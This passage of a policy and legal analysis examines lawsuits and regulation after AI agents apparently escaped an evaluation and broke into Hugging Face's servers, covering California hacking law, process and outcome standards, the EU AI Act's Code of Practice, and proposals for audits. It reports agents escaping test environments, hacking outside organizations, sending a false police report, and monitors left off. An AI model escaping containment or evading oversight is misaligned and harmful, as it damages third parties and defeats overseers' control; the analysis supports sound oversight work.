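OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with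 the charge of obstruction.

The point about other companies is true. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic's models hacked three organizations during testing, and Google's hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper asked about them. Meta reported one case, which it blamed on an outside testing firm's mistake in setting up the environment.

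Common practice is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, however. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, had held tug owners liable in 1932 after tugs without radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The state also has reasons for starting with OpenAI. OpenAI's agents did more damage than the others are known to have done, and the timeline includes later discoveries, such as an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

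OpenAI's complaint of being singled out is stronger as a criticism of enforcement. As with Knight, the accident may have determined which company the government pursued. By contrast, on November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges among other things that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

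### Hacking laws and intent

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would probably have charged that person with hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession. Charging OpenAI would be difficult because hacking laws depend on what the accused knew, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face.

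Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Its claim rests on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer system without permission or cause someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", a legal term that covers viruses and similar code. It wants a court order to stop further attacks (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

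LASST's most novel argument relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The new law removes one defence but leaves at least two others. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It cites the warning signs and alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But OpenAI could have known that its agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Because the plaintiff is LASST and the agents broke into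 Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI can argue that the provision does not apply.

Prosecutors face a similar hurdle in a criminal case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson (2026), for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the statute as it stands for these incidents.

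Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, took the other side in the same article. Kajunju argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it had not known what its models could do, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least arguably knowing. This seems right about recklessness, since a developer that runs the same kind of test again without new precautions is taking a risk it understands. It is less convincing as a reading of the federal policy, which requires awareness of the particular access. A hospital knows that its staff will make some errors this year without knowing of each one as it happens.

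A hacking law's knowledge test also has the bad side effect of making a company legally safer if it watches its models less closely. OpenAI knew little about what its agents were doing in July partly because its monitors were not running on the evaluation. If they had been running and staff had ignored an alert about Hugging Face, the case for a knowing violation would be much stronger. Under a process standard, by contrast, the lack of monitoring is itself the failure.

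### The breach under a process test and an outcome test

On the public record, OpenAI would probably fail a process test, most clearly because it did not monitor its most dangerous tests. It had a sensible reason for reducing its models' refusals, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it declines to try. That reason does not justify leaving out monitoring, which would have left the measurement largely intact. The company was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so extending the system to these tests would have taken fairly little effort. In the terms of the Hand formula, the burden was low and the possible loss was large.

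OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the case against OpenAI, but the estimate is for the system in use in August, after the company had studied the incident. The July version may have caught less.

The test environment is harder to judge. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could not have repaired them beforehand. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could find such flaws, so OpenAI had to allow for the possibility that they would find one in the test environment itself. That made a second safeguard more important. The same reasoning applied to Knight's order router.

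Staff also lacked clear instructions for stopping a run. After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who may halt a run. Companies often improve their rules after an accident, so the change alone does not prove that the old rules were unreasonable. But together with the June decision to let the evaluation continue, it suggests that on-call staff were making a judgement OpenAI had not prepared them for.

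Whether these were failures of design or of implementation depends partly on how one reads the *Preparedness Framework*. If it required monitoring during evaluations, as the state alleges, OpenAI failed to implement its own policy. If it did not, the policy had a serious gap, because it tied most safeguards to a model's release, and the dangerous event happened earlier, during the test that helps decide which safeguards a release needs. An ordinary process standard covers both kinds of failure, while a standard that developers write for themselves, like SB 53's, would cover only the failure to implement.

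An outcome test based on harm gives a quicker and milder answer. Under this test, OpenAI should pay for the damage because its models broke into another company's servers, and nobody needs to settle what its staff understood in May or whether a careful developer would have found the flaws. That simplicity is valuable when outsiders have so little evidence. But OpenAI would pay only for a clean-up at one company and perhaps a few smaller claims, which is little for a developer of its size. The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. They could have done far more harm with the same access if they had been trying to delete data or spread further.

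An outcome test based on risk would take that into account, and the nuisance claim is close to such a test. But risk is hard to measure. Eighty losses of control and one serious break-in are evidence of danger, but they are not enough to calculate the probability of harm. The court would also have to decide how much danger the public must accept from AI research, without any agreed standard.

If Hugging Face's defences had held on July 11 and the agents had given up, OpenAI's monitors would still have been off and its staff would still have let the evaluation run after the June alert, so a process test would give the same result. But there would have been no damage to pay for, and very likely no lawsuit.

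## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

In the European Union, a regulator can challenge a developer's safety procedures before any damage occurs. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and an official Code of Practice sets out what their safety frameworks should contain. The EU therefore writes much more of the standard than California does under SB 53. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator with the power to test the model.

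### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under Article 55, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

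Article 55 requires a company that provides such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how low the risk must be. On its own, it would leave the European Commission, the EU's executive body, with much the same problem the FTC had with LabMD.

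The Code supplies most of the missing detail, but signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and gives Meta as an example of a company that declined. Under Article 55, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and model access. Companies that reject the Code will therefore probably still have to justify their measures against it, which makes it close to a baseline standard for everyone.

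### From the framework to an estimate of risk

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, contains ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The framework must describe when the company will run lighter tests during development, how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives an unredacted copy.

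After releasing a model, the company must assess its framework at least once a year. It must consider whether the framework is appropriate for the risks and whether staff have followed it, which essentially means looking for both design failures and implementation failures. It must also record any lapses and the reasons for them. Under SB 53's yearly review, the company doesn't have to consider whether the framework is good enough. The Code also calls for an earlier assessment after a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks are not acceptable.

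The company then identifies its risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also follow a structured process to look for others. OpenAI, for example, has dropped persuasion from its own main risk categories, but as a signatory it still has to assess manipulation.

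For each risk, the company gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or just a word such as "moderate". The evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company should normally also bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

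These outside evaluators have more freedom than PwC had at Facebook. After releasing a model, the company must give them free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

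Up to this point the Code is a process standard, since a signatory can complete every step whatever the result. The next step also requires an outcome, because a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

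The company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written. It divides each risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a maximum number of deaths. In this respect it resembles METR's template, under which a company proceeds when it judges the risk acceptable.

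The Code is stricter than the template about how the company reaches its answer. The company must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company's next tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its model completes 50% in the company's own tests. If outside testers have usually scored the company's models 15 percentage points higher than its own staff did, the model may already be able to complete more than 60%. A company that applied the margin properly would treat the model as having reached the tier.

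A regulator who thinks the company has accepted too much risk could contest several parts of the decision.

| What the company decides | What the Code requires | How the AI Office could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Where each tier begins | Tiers must be appropriate and measurable | Show that a model could do serious harm before reaching the tier that calls for strong safeguards |
| Whether the model has reached a tier | State-of-the-art evaluations | Test the model itself and get a higher score |
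| How large the safety margin is | An allowance for errors and later changes | Compare the company's past estimates with what its models turned out to do |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough | Sufficient robustness against attack | Have experts try to break them |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Show that one of those conditions has occurred |

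The last row may be the most useful, because the company must commit in advance to what would prove it wrong. A company that wrote "this holds unless someone finds a universal jailbreak" could not easily explain away the one that British testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex. But companies will probably write these conditions cautiously.

The table's middle column is full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so the Commission could still end up in the battle of experts that Judge Tjoflat imagined in LabMD's case, though it would have some advantages over the FTC. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers generally accept, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. So where the Code requires the state of the art, a company can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too. Learned Hand reached a similar conclusion about tugs without radios. The Commission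 also makes the first decision itself, although a company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

Acceptable risk is a weaker outcome standard than it sounds. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a company that took proper care but was unlucky should escape a fine. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observed a similar softening in data protection and British financial regulation, which both nominally require companies to achieve particular outcomes. In practice, regulators publish guidance, treat companies that follow it more leniently, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues think the duty therefore amounts to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. The Code is likely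 to soften Article 55 in the same way.

### Safeguards, reports and incidents

The Code lists examples of safeguards, such as filtering a model's outputs or releasing it first to vetted users, but lets companies choose among them. It is more specific about security, where a company must state which attackers it is defending against. These must include outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, as well as insiders, a category that covers an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. An inspector could test this standard, unlike a promise of "reasonable safeguards", by hiring ten such professionals to try to break in.

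Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the justification for accepting the risk, the evaluation results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office check the quality of each test, whereas scores alone would show only that someone had run it. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

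Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, and the board must check whether the people managing risk have enough staff, money and computing power. TD Bank's flat compliance budget would have been hard to reconcile with that duty.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm, and they start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

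- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU of that attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it had not reported an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

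The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 is more useful to outside critics. The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI from published documents, but in Europe most of the equivalent evidence would go to the regulator.

### The Commission's powers and inquiries

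The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and restrict, withdraw or recall them from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

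The AI Office first used these powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The questions for the most advanced developers covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release.

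In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), one subject of the office's early requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

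The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of these questions concern procedures, though harm prompted them, as it prompted the SEC's case against Knight.

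The inquiries had not become formal investigations by December 6. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers testing

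Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear whether the Act applies at that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that an unreleased model has no provider and creates no duties.

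Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks lawmakers never considered that agents might escape from a test, and calls it a stretch to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

The Commission has given two accounts of how the Act applies to testing, and they are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and mitigate risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". By that account, a careless test could break the law even if nothing went wrong. But an anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", and said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared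 such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The broader reading has textual support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The Code also refers to development before a model reaches the market, although a voluntary code cannot extend the law it explains. The two readings can be partly reconciled if the duties cover the whole history of any model that a company eventually releases. A company would then have to manage risks while developing its next product, but the Act would not cover a model it never meant to release.

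That reading would be a problem for the Commission, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it was already on the market, so the exemption would not cover it. The Commission could also argue that the incident exposed faults in how OpenAI assesses risk generally, including for the models it sells. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

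The official's position would also make a company's accountability for its testing depend on the result, because the Act would apply only once an escaped model had had an effect in the EU. Two companies could run the same test with the same monitors missing, and the Commission could act only against the one whose model escaped and had such an effect. Article 55 would still be written as a process standard, but the Commission could apply it only after harm had occurred.

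OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before then, although the duties already applied.

Even if the Commission wins these arguments, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, would do nothing about OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market and which OpenAI had already taken out of use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on what could prevent the next incident, such as restricting internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problems. Compliance with such an order would be easy to check, but the order would regulate testing directly, which is where the Commission's authority is most in doubt.

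### Ticking boxes

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, argue that the Act's detailed rules tend to turn compliance into a "binary tick-box activity". A regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests, completed its documents and reported its incidents without judging whether it did any of this well. Following the rules makes AI safer only if lawmakers correctly predicted which procedures would prevent harm. Reed and colleagues also think such rules can be too rigid for some uses of AI while missing risks that nobody foresaw when the Act was written.

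Their criticism is aimed at the Act as a whole, and it fits some parts better than others. The Code has many requirements that can simply be checked off, including version numbers, changelogs and deadlines in business days. A company could meet all of these with a framework as hollow as the checklists at Texas City. But the most important duties in the Code are hard to reduce to a yes or no. Judging whether a safety margin is "appropriate", for example, requires looking at the tests behind it. For these duties, vagueness is a greater danger than box-ticking.

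The best reply to the criticism is that the Commission can check the paperwork. It can request the records behind a Model Report, ask for more samples from an evaluation, and test the model. In the password example from Gray's study of privacy audits, the equivalent is trying to set a weak password instead of just reading the policy.

The AI Office may not have enough people to do this often, which was also OSHA's problem before the Texas City explosion. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the work on the safety chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay so that the AI Office could compete for technical experts. In October 2026 the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk,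 2026). Uuk also summarized an open letter to EU leaders from the following month, which warned that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company had used and how its models had scored in evaluations.

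## Proposals for state-set standards, outside verification and liability

The EU's AI Office can dispute a developer's view of what risk is acceptable, but SB 53 does not clearly give any California official that power. Since the Hugging Face incident, officials, advocacy groups and some developers have proposed ways to close that gap. Government could write minimum standards, outside reviewers could check what companies do, or courts could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The proposals overlap, but each has a different party decide how much safety is enough.

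### Minimum standards written by government

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state had drawn up with advice from four outside experts. The central recommendation, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, including tests of unreleased models, where the EU's authority is in doubt.

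According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

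None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists several supporters, including AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI. AVERI wants a special legislative session.

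Newsom has changed his position considerably since he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recounts his objection that the bill set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to drop that objection, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not deployed to the public.

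The recommendations would have the state define adequate safety, with reference to national and international standards. If the state uses words like "appropriate" in its standards, it will have the same trouble enforcing them that the FTC had with LabMD.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint that sets out the process in more detail. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework on five kinds of risk, explain why its tests are sufficient, and state its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers'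 own commitments, government testing, independent research and its examiners' findings, but could require more than common industry practice. SaferAI's grades suggest that the regulator could raise standards considerably just by collecting the best promises companies have already made.

ARI also proposes a ratchet, under which the regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This assumes that someone can measure the margin. The ratchet could also make developers more secretive, since a stronger safeguard that one company demonstrates may become compulsory in the next cycle. But a company already ahead might welcome a rule that forces its competitors to catch up, and government examiners would see some good practices whether or not companies published them.

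The examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework (compliance assurance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). These checks correspond roughly to looking for implementation failures and design failures, respectively. ARI would eventually let private firms do much of the compliance work, but never judge adequacy.

If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI thinks further development or deployment should stop until they resolved the disagreement. GPT-5.3-Codex was already on sale while OpenAI and its critics argued about a missing safeguard. Under ARI's rule, the developer would bear the burden of any delay, which would give it a strong reason to write clearly. But a mistaken or overcautious regulator could do a lot of damage with such a rule. ARI proposes a stricter check on its separate emergency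 power. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI presents its plan partly as a replacement for improvised federal action. It says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. Newsom, by contrast, accuses the administration of leaving regulation to the companies. Both complaints are partly about the lack of a published standard.

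### OpenAI's request and the cost to smaller firms

The Next Web reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed, with changes including a monitoring requirement. An emergency shutdown power depends on some form of monitoring. OpenAI took about a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and the state could not have ordered a shutdown during that time because nobody knew whose agents they were. A 48-hour reporting deadline would not have helped either.

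A common objection to such rules is that they favour large firms. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the breach, so a legal duty would cost it little extra, while a competitor might have to build a system from scratch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with outside reviews, because some costs are fixed however narrow the review is. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion.

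The strength of this objection depends mostly on the threshold. ARI's blueprint would reach only a handful of companies that can afford to spend $100 million on training. California's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", and the objection would be much stronger if the state applied the same duties to a start-up. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but a monitoring duty would have addressed the clearest fault in its own procedures.

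### The case for leaving the standards to companies

The more fundamental objection to government standards is that nobody knows enough to write them. On November 10, eight days before Newsom's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a defence of SB 53's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed.

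They would let companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government would then verify the companies' claims and use what it learns to write better policy. They accept that further policy should follow SB 53, and want California to build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

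This is a good argument against fixing today's tests in law, but it is weaker against minimum requirements that don't depend on the state of the science, such as a duty to monitor dangerous experiments or to name someone who can stop one. The argument also depends on outside verification, which no California law yet requires.

One of the writers has since taken a job at the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI.

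### What SB 813 and AB 1405 enact

California took a first step towards verification on September 9, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing AI risks. A company may pay a designated organization market rates for a review, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

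The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. Newsom has told agencies to speed up work on both laws.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, and SB 813 states explicitly that a company can develop and release AI in California without an audit. The final amendments to the bill, on August 24, removed provisions that would have created a state commission and directed the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed both removals but still opposed the bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were unfinished. Less than three months later, the governor recommended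 that the state write standards.

Without state-set standards, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework but has little to measure the framework against, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

AB 1405 requires a useful report, in which the auditor must describe any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Readers would have learned a good deal about PwC's assessments of Facebook from a description of such gaps. But the auditor's duty is to give the report to the company, so the public may never see it. Licensed accountants can also meet the law's reporting and independence requirements by following their profession's rules, including its standards for attestation, the method PwC used at Facebook.

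### Whether passing a review protects a developer

SB 813 was originally meant to reward developers for accepting review. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private organization had certified. Another early version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered weaker protection. In an injury lawsuit, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have to prove otherwise.

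Even the weaker version would have mattered a great deal. Evidence of carelessness is usually held by the company, so an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate without having seen the tests behind it. Certifiers would also have been selling something very valuable, so developers might have looked for the most lenient one.

The final law drops both protections. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can present a good audit in court, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something. This resembles the usual American rule on safety regulations, under which compliance is evidence of care but does not prove it. ARI's blueprint is at least as strict, and rules out any immunity, safe harbour or presumption in the developer's favour.

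The compromise gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit, since a favorable one helps somewhat in court but an unfavorable one could be the best evidence against them. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing a company knew of a danger and did nothing may help to establish negligence, and that employees may hold back information for that reason. Developers that expect to do well are the most likely to commission an audit. Immunity would have attracted more developers but disadvantaged the people they might injure, so a compulsory audit seems the better solution.

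### Turning a commitment into controls

A reviewer checking a safety framework first has to make its promises measurable. Homewood and colleagues describe a method that auditors already use in finance and technology. For each commitment, someone writes an objective that the company must meet to keep that commitment. The company then identifies controls, the specific policies, processes or technical measures that support the objective. The assessor tests a random selection of these controls and notes any failures.

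Suppose a developer promises to maintain an up-to-date safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough. In the paper's mock rubric, the objective is that the safety case "remains accurate after the deployment of the model". The reviewer marks each of the five controls supporting this objective as implemented or not. The controls below are from the rubric, but the evidence and findings are invented.

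| Control | What the reviewer looks at | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Two staff members are the designated monitors of the safety case | Job descriptions, and an interview with each | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol, and records of three recent alerts | Unclear: the protocol exists, but the engineer on duty had never read it |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Twenty randomly chosen complaints, traced from arrival to decision | Yes |
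| Staff review the threat model every quarter | Dated minutes | No: nobody held the third-quarter review |
| Staff meet about the safety case after each release | The release calendar, compared with meeting records | Yes |

This is far easier to check than the original promise, because the company either held a review in the third quarter or did not. The second row still requires judgement. Its control is to maintain a protocol, and a company could argue, as M.D. Anderson did about encryption, that it has one. A better control would require the engineer to use the protocol, which a reviewer could test by staging an alert.

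Sampling saves money but misses some failures. If one of the five controls has failed and the reviewer tests two at random, the chance of finding the failure is only 40%.

A more serious weakness is that none of the five controls tests whether the safety case is accurate. The monitors could hold every meeting on time and keep approving an argument that a new jailbreak had already refuted. To detect this, someone would have to attack the model's safeguards and compare the result with the claims in the safety case. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their paper is about compliance and they leave adequacy to a different kind of review. The company or a firm it hires also chooses the controls, much as Facebook's managers chose the assertions that PwC tested.

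An alternative is to grade how mature a process is. In the paper's example, a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. At the lowest of five levels, it makes few or no forecasts. At the third, which is the usual target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in decisions. At the fifth, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. The fifth level is unusual because it depends on whether the forecasts came true, which adds a measure of results to a review of procedures.

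Neither method can make up for a promise that is too vague. If a framework commits a company only to "appropriate" safeguards, whoever writes the controls effectively sets the standard.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets, but have little experience with frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two. They also warn that reviewers can be a security risk, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

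Even expert auditors face commercial pressure to please their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Existing laws and the new proposals address this pressure differently.

| | SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's recommendations | ARI's blueprint |
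|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer undergo review? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | Perhaps the state | Government examiners do the work at first. Later, the developer chooses one private reviewer for each kind of risk and the government assigns another. |
| How does the reviewer get paid? | By the developer, whatever the result | By the developer, with a surcharge for a public computing service | By the developer, through a fund the regulator runs, with a cap on income from any one client |
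| What can a bad reviewer lose? | Its designation or registration | Its licence | Its accreditation, and eventually any protection from lawsuits |

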